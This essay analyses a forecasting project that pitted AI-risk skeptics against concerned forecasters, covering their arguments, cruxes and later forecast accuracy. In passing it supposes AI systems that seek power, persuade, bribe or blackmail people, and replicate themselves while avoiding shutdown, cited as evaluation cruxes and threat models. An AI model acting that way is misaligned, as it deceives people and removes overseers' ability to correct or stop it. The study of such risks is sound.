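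One skeptic's first forecast was a millionth of a percent. On a call, the skeptic raised the question of whether the next seven years would change that forecast, and put the chance at about half, with any change almost certainly upward. Anyone who expects to raise an estimate later already has a reason to raise it now, so the skeptic multiplied it by ten. The skeptic later revised it to a ten-thousandth of a percent, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Changes of this size in such low forecasts are weak evidence of anyone's view of AI.

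The best evidence that doubt comes from unfamiliarity is from the skeptic who was most worried at the start, putting the chance of AI catastrophe at 3%. A discussion of instrumental convergence led this skeptic to take it more seriously as a danger, as the hypothesis predicts. But the skeptic later decided that regulation would probably hold the technology back by restricting open-source work, and finished at 2%.

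As a group, the skeptics changed their estimates far less than the unfamiliarity hypothesis predicts. Their median rose by a fifth, while their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. At both the start and the end, every skeptic was less worried than every member of the concerned group.

The strict definition of catastrophe explains only some of the gap. The institute also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%. The skeptics' figure was roughly ten times their figure for existential catastrophe, so they think killing everyone is much harder than killing most people.

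### How well each side understood the other

After the project, the institute asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the answers under short headings, so readers can compare how people put their own case with how their opponents put it. In these answers, "alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

| Case | In its own side's answers | In the other side's answers |
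|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Several things, many of them unprecedented, would have to go wrong |
| Low risk | Killing everyone is hard | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people isn't |
| Low risk | Theory shouldn't count for much without real examples | The case for danger is mostly theoretical |
| Low risk | People will probably solve alignment and control | People have controlled other dangerous technologies |
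| Low risk | There is too little evidence that AI will want to harm many people | (no matching heading) |
| Low risk | 2100 is too soon | (no matching heading) |
| High risk | Survival requires many things to go right | (no matching heading) |
| High risk | Past frequencies are a poor guide to something this new | Past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented |
| High risk | Progress is fast and on a steep path | Progress has been fast, often faster than predicted |
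| High risk | Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
| High risk | Alignment is hard and nobody knows how to do it | Alignment is technically difficult |
| High risk | Short-term incentives may make AI companies careless | Incentives may make developers less cautious |
| High risk | (no matching heading) | Powerful, poorly understood technology is inherently risky |

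The concerned group's summary closely matches the skeptics' arguments. It has no heading for two of them, but some members of the group clearly knew them. One wrote that killing everyone probably requires an AI that actively wants to. Another said that the skeptics' most helpful point was how long it may take to work AI into the economy.

The one item missing from the skeptics' summary matters more. It was the first argument on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right. A reader pointed out the omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the project. Only one concerned participant gave that answer in the survey, but it had come up on the forum, where a concerned participant with the alias Teshi used it to explain the whole disagreement.

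Teshi wrote that skeptics list the events that must all happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, which gives a low chance of extinction. Teshi and many others on the concerned side instead multiply the probabilities of the events that must all happen for humanity to survive. If each list has four events with even odds, the skeptics' method gives about a 6% chance of extinction, and Teshi's gives about a 6% chance of survival. The answer depends on which outcome one treats as the default. Skeptics who left out the concerned side's default of extinction had learned the separate arguments for danger without the assumption that gives them much of their force.

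The skeptics' version is also a little softer. It describes instrumental convergence as something that "may be likely", where the concerned side's version has "is likely". This could reflect bias, since the bias hypothesis predicts distortion at the most unwelcome steps, but people also often hedge when they state a view they don't hold. At least one skeptic, Blake (also an alias), didn't hedge at all. He or she answered in the voice of an exasperated opponent, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" and their failure to explain why instrumental convergence shouldn't be a concern.

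Skeptics were also much more likely than the concerned to name precaution as one of the best arguments for concern. They wrote that people should prepare for a disaster that would be bad enough, even if it is unlikely. This argument may have appealed to skeptics because it gives no reason to think a disaster is likely, so they could accept it without changing their forecasts.

Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied or very satisfied and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants said that their opponents misunderstood their arguments or got the facts wrong. The institute never asked participants directly whether the other side had understood them. It also didn't ask the concerned to grade the skeptics' summaries without knowing who wrote them, which would have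 been a harder test than the organizers' comparison.

The forum threads show more clearly how deep the understanding went. A skeptic called Eve posted an essay by Andrei Plakhov, a technical lead at the Russian company Yandex, which argues that instrumental convergence applies to machines with unlimited goals. Plakhov says engineers don't build such machines. They use regularization, a training technique that favors small and simple solutions, so a real factory system would aim to make plenty of paper clips with limited time and resources. Such a system might steal or ignore safety rules, but it would gain nothing by seizing the planet.

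Wesley, on the concerned side, replied that this answered a view that worried machine learning researchers mostly don't hold. They think the AI would understand what people meant but wouldn't care. Wesley also linked to a paper on power-seeking. It extends an earlier result, which already covered agents with limited goals, to other kinds of agent, such as those that settle for a good enough outcome. Eve objected that the paper never mentioned regularization. Wesley answered that its results cover a broad class of agents, including the ones Plakhov describes, and suggested that Eve had only searched the paper for the word. After several heated messages, Eve took the blame for the tone and the two agreed to look for a narrower question.

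Eve was familiar with the case for danger and discussed the training of language models in some detail, but started from a version of the argument that Wesley considered out of date, much as Yampolskiy says skeptics do. Correcting this didn't end the disagreement but shifted it to whether the ordinary misbehavior of a limited system would become catastrophic in a powerful enough one. Informed people can disagree about that.

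### What the two sides expect from AI

At a participant's suggestion, the institute surveyed both groups about a range of futures. They gave nearly the same odds that AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median skeptic put the chance at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. So these skeptics don't hold the view Bengio often hears, that human-level AI is impossible or centuries away.

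The institute asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future and have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never".

This leaves about 350 years between AI that can do nearly all mental work and AI that is in charge, and Rosenberg and colleagues called three skeptics to ask why. One reason they gave was that the last few percent of tasks might be the ones that matter, as with self-driving cars, which could handle most situations long before they could handle all of them. Robots might also lag behind software, and AI would need good robots to have power over the physical world. AI might run out of useful training data, or people might build powerful AI and decide not to use it widely, because of cost or by agreement.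 The median skeptic put the chance of that last outcome by 2100 at about 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned.

The concerned answered that human-level AI would speed up AI research, so the last few percent wouldn't take long. They also doubted that an AI would need robots, since it could persuade, bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. The skeptics had sensible reasons to expect a delay, but none obviously supports a delay of several centuries. Rosenberg and colleagues list the gap among their open questions.

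The two sides came closest on the very long run. The institute asked about a group of severe harms, which included extinction, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and a world in which life satisfaction in the median country is below 4 out of 10. (It was about 5.7 in the early 2020s.)

| Chance that AI causes at least one of these harms | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
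| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, which is why the skeptics' first three add up to more than the fourth.

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) opens with the finding that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. This counts against the idea that skeptics have never grasped how AI could be dangerous, because people who hadn't would be unlikely to put the chance at 30%. Several skeptics also found their own estimates alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

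However, the agreement is partly a matter of wording, because the two groups had different harms in mind. For the period before 2100, the skeptics put most of their 7.6% on futures in which people survive but live badly, for example under an AI-run surveillance state. They put the chance that a powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction by then at about 0.02%, while the concerned put it at 12%. A forecast for the year 3023 is even harder to take literally than one for 2100. The safest reading is that both sides regard AI as dangerous in the long run but disagree about whether extinction is a serious possibility this century.

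### Slow change and long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to general assumptions about the world. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They pointed out that old technologies last longer than predicted and that new ones take longer to spread than their inventors expect. The concerned tended to start from the history of species. When humans arrived on a continent, its large mammals often died out, so the concerned thought the arrival of something much more intelligent than people looked bad for people.

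Both sides accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. The skeptics think it is the claim that AI will kill off humanity, which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned think it is the claim that humanity will go on living safely alongside machines far smarter than people.

The two groups also differed in their economic forecasts. The median skeptic gave a 2% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median concerned participant gave 43%. The highest probability any skeptic gave was 11.2%, while the lowest any concerned participant gave was 15%.

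A skeptic called Kim gave reasons to expect slow change. Many technologies help to improve themselves without causing explosive growth. Books helped people learn to print more books, and computer chips helped engineers design better chips. Kim also doubted that a shortage of very smart people was holding back AI research, since the world has millions of them and the AI companies employ a few hundred. If an AI researcher cost about as much as a human one, adding more AI researchers might not change much.

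Xander, from the concerned side, replied that the number of people inventing things has been the main limit on growth throughout history. More people meant more inventions, which produced the resources to support more people, until population growth slowed in the 1960s. AI could restart this loop and make it much faster, because building a data center takes far less time than raising a child. Xander also thought that AI researchers would be much cheaper than human ones. Dean, another skeptic, answered that data centers take years to build and that factories couldn't make even five times as many of the necessary chips. All three understood the argument for rapid growth but disagreed about which shortage would slow growth down.

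The groups also differed in how much they trusted arguments with many steps. Blake listed earlier fears that had sounded well reasoned, such as the population bomb and the Y2K bug, and suspected that theories about AI would fail in the same way because the world is too complex for them. Gus had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be quite skeptical of them. The concerned relied more on such arguments, but one of them, Stella, granted that long arguments built on vague concepts and without direct evidence are often wrong.

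In a recorded call with Blake, Wesley compared humanity to a driver who can still steer but whose accelerator is stuck, so the car keeps speeding up. Wesley couldn't say exactly how the car would crash but was fairly sure that it would unless someone fixed the engine. Blake wouldn't have been surprised by a crash either, but thought that forecasting extinction by 2100 was like predicting that the car would crash between mile 1 and mile 1.1.

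Wesley then asked about the separate steps. Blake didn't rule out AI powerful enough to kill everyone, didn't think current safeguards looked sufficient, and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how anyone could believe all this and still put the risk at one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for the many outcomes nobody had thought of. Blake said this might be fair. Wesley asked why nearly all of those unknown outcomes should leave humans alive.

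Blake had said only that each step was possible or uncertain, which is compatible with a low total probability, as with Carlsmith's six claims. So Blake was not refusing to follow premises to their conclusion, as a concerned reader may think. Wesley's question is harder to answer. Complexity is a reason to distrust any detailed story of the future, including those in which people come through safely, so it doesn't by itself favor a low estimate. To get from "nobody can predict this" to one in a thousand, one has to assume that humanity survives unless something unusual happens. That assumption may well be right, given how long humanity has lasted, but Blake and Wesley did not discuss what would justify it.

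Some readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's account doubted that these are differences in worldview. One pointed out that the concerned might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, because someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while someone who predicts more of the same can point to the past. Rosenberg and colleagues say they would like to find out whether the two groups also treat long arguments differently in other debates. Until someone does, the worldview hypothesis fits these conversations well but could be describing the disagreement instead of explaining it.

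### How strong the evidence is

In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues report "moderate evidence" against the idea that poor engagement, weak participants or misunderstanding explains the disagreement. In their conclusion, they call the same results "strong evidence", but "moderate" is the better description.

One reason is how the institute chose the skeptics. They had already spent months in a tournament where people made the case for danger, and they had still given AI-caused extinction less than a 1% chance. Anyone those arguments had persuaded would have been ineligible. The project therefore tested whether more exposure changes the minds of people who were unmoved by the first round of arguments, and it is weaker evidence about skeptics who have never read anything on the subject. However, more than half of the superforecasters met the 1% condition, since their median forecast at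 the end of the tournament was 0.38%.

The project also had no control group. The institute could have asked a second set of similar skeptics for their forecasts in April and June 2023, without any reading or calls in between. That would have shown how much people changed their forecasts just by following the news, which in those two months included a public warning about AI from many of the field's leading figures. Without that comparison, the effect of the debates could have been somewhat larger or smaller than the total change over the two months. The closest comparison is with the few tournament forecasters who mostly stood by their answers in May 2023.

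Only about seven of the eighty hours were also direct conversation, with about four spent on calls every two weeks and three in question sessions. The rest went on reading, forum posts and forecasts for 37 other questions about AI. Participants still spent more time on AI than people in the tournament, who had about 50 hours to cover every kind of disaster. But Nielsen needed several months to decide what he thought, and someone who believes that it takes a year of study to understand the case for danger could dismiss this result too.

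People can also summarize an argument well without fully understanding it. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper level of understanding may take longer to reach. A student can list the causes of the First World War without seeing why they made war likely. The missing argument about survival suggests that some of the skeptics may have had a similar gap in understanding, and Wesley's bafflement at Blake suggests that the concerned had one too.

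However, the institute gave the concerned side most of the advantages. Staff at a foundation sympathetic to that side recommended the reading and many of the advocates, and the skeptics heard from more experts on the risk in the question sessions. So it is hard to argue that these skeptics heard only a weak version of the case, which is what Yampolskiy says about skeptics in general and what some readers said about the tournament.

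A rough calculation shows why "moderate" seems right. Someone might put the chance of seeing so little movement at 25% if unfamiliarity were the main cause of these people's doubt, and at 90% if something else were. The first figure is as high as 25% because the institute had picked people whose views hadn't moved the first time. These estimates give a likelihood ratio of 3.6 against unfamiliarity, which would lower a 50% credence in that explanation to about 22%. Both estimates are guesses, and a reader who thinks 80 hours was ample would choose a figure lower than 25% and get a stronger result.

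The calculation doesn't separate bias from a difference in worldview. People in adversarial collaborations seldom give up their positions, so the skeptics' lack of movement need not be stubbornness. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their academic opponents, found that about 34% reported a change of belief on either side, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars usually had new data from joint studies, while the skeptics and the concerned had only each other's reasoning and two months of news. Five of the eleven concerned participants didn't change their estimates either.

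## What would change each side's mind, and how earlier forecasts have fared

The organizers of the 2023 collaboration also asked both sides what would change their minds. If people say in advance what they would believe after a particular event, others can later check whether they do believe it. Participants and organizers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to answer and four that took about an hour. All but one of the questions were about events by 2030.

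For each question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen, and the probability they would give to an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The organizers then calculated the probability of catastrophe each person should give if the event didn't happen, since the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average to the person's current one.

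### What a crux is worth

Value of information is how much someone can expect to learn about the risk of catastrophe from finding out whether a crux happens. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. They would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these estimates average 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25).

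This person has a 20% chance of moving down by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of moving up by 4.7, so the average move is about 7.5 points. Rosenberg and colleagues score the crux on a logarithmic scale instead, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The score is the expected fall in uncertainty:

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

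Here p is the present estimate, c is the chance of the event, and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates with and without it. H(p) is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), a standard measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero when someone is certain. With base-10 logarithms, the person in the example starts with an uncertainty of 0.2442 and expects to have 0.2315 left, so the crux is worth 0.0127. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth the full 0.2442, so this crux is worth about 5% as much.

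The answer to a crux question may also make no difference to a forecaster's estimate of the risk. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data from the project, the skeptic Eve gave a 15% chance to an event with two conditions: AI plays a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks before 2030, and a breach kills or injures at least a hundred people. Eve would put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not this happened.

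### Why skeptics expect to change so little

The skeptics expected their estimates to move far less in absolute terms than the concerned did. Most of that difference follows from the skeptics' lower starting estimates, so it is weak evidence that they are closed-minded.

A skeptic who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.1% can consistently expect at most a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%. This is because a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%, so the estimate would have to fall to zero in every other case, and any higher chance would push the average above 0.1%. By the same reasoning, someone at 25% can consistently expect up to a 76% chance of falling to 1%. An open-minded skeptic and an open-minded worrier will therefore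 make very different predictions about their own future views.

The percentage of the oracle's value allows for this, and the skeptics' questions score slightly higher on that measure. When Rosenberg and colleagues picked out the most informative question for each person, the median question was worth 9.5% of the oracle's value for skeptics and 5.3% for the concerned. For a skeptic whose estimate is 1%, a question worth 9.5% could be about an event with a 20% chance of happening, where the estimate would rise to 3.4% if it happened and fall to 0.4% if it didn't.

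Although the arithmetic limits how likely a large change can be, it hardly limits how large the change should be after a very surprising event. One question was about two separate events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The median skeptic gave this a 0.25% chance and would then put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.3%. Someone whose initial risk estimate was 0.1% could consistently have gone as high as 40% after an event that unlikely. The skeptics' answer was so low because they expect society to respond well to early disasters and think killing everyone is very hard. Concerned readers would argue with them more effectively by questioning those two beliefs than by complaining about small updates.

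### The cruxes each side named

The table gives the median answers to seven of the questions. For comparison, the two groups started with median risk estimates of 0.1% and 25%. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't average out exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
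| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI-caused extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
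| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI solves novel math problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

For both groups, the most informative question by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics, most of whom were superforecasters, would learn most from a change among superforecasters, and the concerned from a change among alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect a respected colleague who changes position to have learned something new. That is sensible for one person but less so for a group, because if every superforecaster waits for the others to change their minds, good evidence could go unused for a long time.

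The skeptics wouldn't change their estimates at all if alignment researchers became half as worried. This is less dismissive than it looks, because a researcher who goes from 20% to 10% is still a hundred times more worried than a skeptic at 0.1%. Both groups gave alignment a 5% chance of being solved. A solution would remove almost all of the concerned side's worry, but the median skeptic's estimate wouldn't change. The skeptics' low estimates evidently don't depend on whether anyone finds a theoretical solution. Some expect ordinary testing and safeguards to work well enough, and others don't expect AI to be able to kill everyone by 2100.

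Six questions had no value for the median person on either side. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Another was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models that independently show instrumental convergence. Skeptics say they want real examples instead of theory, but Gus, a skeptic who had already reviewed a paper claiming such a result and expected more, concluded only that people wouldn't trust AI to act on its own. He may have been discounting the evidence he had asked for. But Ume, on the concerned side, wouldn't update much either, because such examples are easy to produce, and Wesley thought everything depended on who judged them.

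The exact numbers deserve little weight. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that with so few participants, chance could explain the ranking of many of the questions. For example, the concerned side's median risk after rising death tolls was 37% on a ten-minute version of the question, well above their starting point, but 17% on the one-hour version, well below it. On the longer version, some may have thought harder about how governments would react.

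### The crux that would bring the two sides closest

The answer to a crux can change two people's forecasts a lot without bringing them closer together. Value of discrimination measures how much less two people can expect to disagree once they know the answer, and it is negative if they can expect to disagree more. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine that Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they should almost agree.

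The real participants had no crux like that. Their best one was whether, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals (now METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar organization would find that leading AI models can devise effective ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild". This question would reduce disagreement most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

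Blake and Yael were the pair with the median result:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if evaluators report it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's two forecasts of the finding into a single chance of about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that chance gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On their logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%, which they translate into 1.2 points. By either measure, the best shared crux would on average close about a twentieth of the gap.

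If evaluators report the finding, Blake and Yael will disagree more than before. The expected agreement comes entirely from the more likely case, in which 2030 arrives without the finding and Yael becomes less worried. Among the skeptics as a group, the median estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, to 1%, after a positive finding, but they thought the finding so unlikely that this rise adds little to the expected agreement.

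As of late 2026, the question still has four years to run, and both sides may dispute whatever answer it gets. James, a skeptic, pointed out in advance that the models might only barely have these abilities, that the finding wouldn't require them to harm anyone, and that it would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. Some of the concerned participants also thought a positive finding could be good news, because evaluators would have caught the danger in time. Alex Lawsen, who commented on the project, suggested that when people forecast what they would believe after an alarming event, those who already expect danger imagine a serious version of it, while those who don't imagine one that only just meets the definition. Both sides could then think the same event confirmed their own view.

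Any single question therefore explains only 5% to 10% of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask what people would believe if several surprising things happened together, so the total effect of the next few years could be larger. Or perhaps no events by 2030 would settle much about the following seventy years.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 short-range questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by then, and reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. AI did better than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off.

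| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
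| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In 2022 the superforecasters expected AI to win an Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts expected 2030. That happened in 2025, so the superforecasters' forecast was ten years too late and the experts' was five.

On average, the experts gave these four results about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four had much the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so a reasonable estimate is that together they favor the experts' picture of AI progress by around 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for the separate questions would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent. The results are evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better, though even they thought the actual results unlikely.

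Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So the superforecasters don't always underestimate new technology. They expected slower change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

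Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual forecaster did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly.

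Accuracy also had no clear connection with views on long-range risk. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy, and the most accurate were neither clearly more nor clearly less worried than the least accurate. Short-range scores therefore don't help us decide whom to trust about 2100. The result also counts against both versions of the debunking charge, because if either skeptics or the concerned were generally careless thinkers, we would expect it to affect their scores. However, the scores combine subjects as different as nuclear weapons and hydrogen prices, so they could easily hide a difference in how well people understand AI.

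### Forecasts made since the tournament

Forecasters in 2022 underestimated AI progress before ChatGPT existed, and many later forecasters did so even after its release. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less.

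Todd's most striking example is from mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report from a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, had been more optimistic. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd himself gave only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027, even though he had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030.

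Todd also forecast that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but the best score had already reached 94% by September. He says he made these errors partly because he assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly slow down again. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by a steady number of points, when early on they tend to multiply. Even someone who is very worried about AI can make both mistakes, without any motive to underestimate it.

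Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which people forecast several AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters were too low by 20 points. But these forecasts covered only one year, and the larger errors in the tournament and in Todd's review were mostly in forecasts over longer periods.

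Some people concerned about AI catastrophe expected faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI that automates its own research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. They had expected AI to score 85% on a test of fixing real software problems by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Todd still considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, and notes that it described the course of events its writers considered most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast.

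The leaders of AI companies also forecast well. In Todd's judgment, they were only slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. They also have the clearest financial reason to exaggerate. Anyone who had discounted their forecasts for that reason would have missed some of the best information about AI progress, which illustrates the danger of judging claims by the motives of the people who make them.

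The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration expected people to take a long time to put new AI abilities to use, and that part of their view has held up so far. The economy has changed slowly even though what AI can do has advanced very fast. Like most forecasters, Todd expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Two or three years can't show whether this pattern will last.

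### Have the skeptics updated?

The institute's monthly survey, LEAP, is the closest thing to a follow-up with the eleven skeptics, because it includes superforecasters as well as AI experts and members of the public. Its forecasters are a different group and its questions differ from the 2023 cruxes, so it can't show whether the skeptics changed their minds as they had said they would. But it does show whether similar people respond to news about AI.

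In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which closed roughly half of the gap between them. Of the individual respondents, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

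On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. The median superforecaster expects AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030. Both groups give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. In 2022, the superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

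The definitions differ, so these figures show the direction of change better than its size. The 2022 definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or transform the world to a similar degree, while LEAP's covers only work that is mainly non-physical. LEAP also asked people to predict what the panel would agree on, which isn't quite the same as predicting what will happen. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* caught an error of this kind in the institute's report of an earlier question, and the institute corrected it.

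These results are about how powerful AI will be and when, not how dangerous it will be. Superforecasters have become more impressed by AI, but 70% of them expect its general effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

Superforecasters also take the risk of smaller AI disasters seriously. In a LEAP survey from May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. People who refused to think about harm from AI would be unlikely to give an estimate as high as the superforecasters did.

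The institute's post gives the LEAP experts' median forecasts, but no figure for superforecasters, for a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly enough to match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave 12% for the same kind of catastrophe without assuming rapid progress. The LEAP experts are thus less worried, even after four years of surprisingly fast progress. The difference is probably a selection effect rather than a response to that progress, because the tournament drew many of its experts from circles where worry about AI is common.

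### Does underestimating progress show bias about danger?

The superforecasters have underestimated AI progress at least twice, in 2022 and 2025, both times by more than the experts did. The bias hypothesis predicts repeated errors in the direction that suits the forecaster. But it is hard to see how these errors suited the superforecasters, who build their reputations on accuracy and stood to earn less in the tournament if they were wrong. Many people on the more worried side also underestimated progress, though by less, and some, such as Lifland and Kokotajlo, overestimated it.

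A general belief that the world changes slowly explains the pattern better. People who held it would expect every burst of progress to fade, be wrong each time it didn't, and revise their view only after several surprises. Unfamiliarity with AI research probably contributed too, since the experts' advantage was largest on the questions where knowledge of the field should help most. A concerned reader could fairly call the belief in slow change a bad habit of thought about AI, but it helped the superforecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture, and they revised further than the experts did when the evidence against it grew.

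The more important question is how much a mistake about progress should change an estimate of danger. After the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk was 0.225%, rising to 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance that it would was 13%. Someone who held all three median views would therefore put the risk at about 0.11% if it didn't arrive by then.

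The same calculation can be done with the newer timelines. The LEAP superforecasters' answers imply a 40% to 80% chance that artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2070. Combining this with the 2022 answers would give an extinction risk of about 0.5% to 0.8%. This is only a rough guide, since it combines medians from different people and treats LEAP's easier definition as if it were the old one. But even if the superforecasters had been certain of the arrival, their estimate of the risk would have been only 1%, while the AI experts gave 6% on the same assumption.

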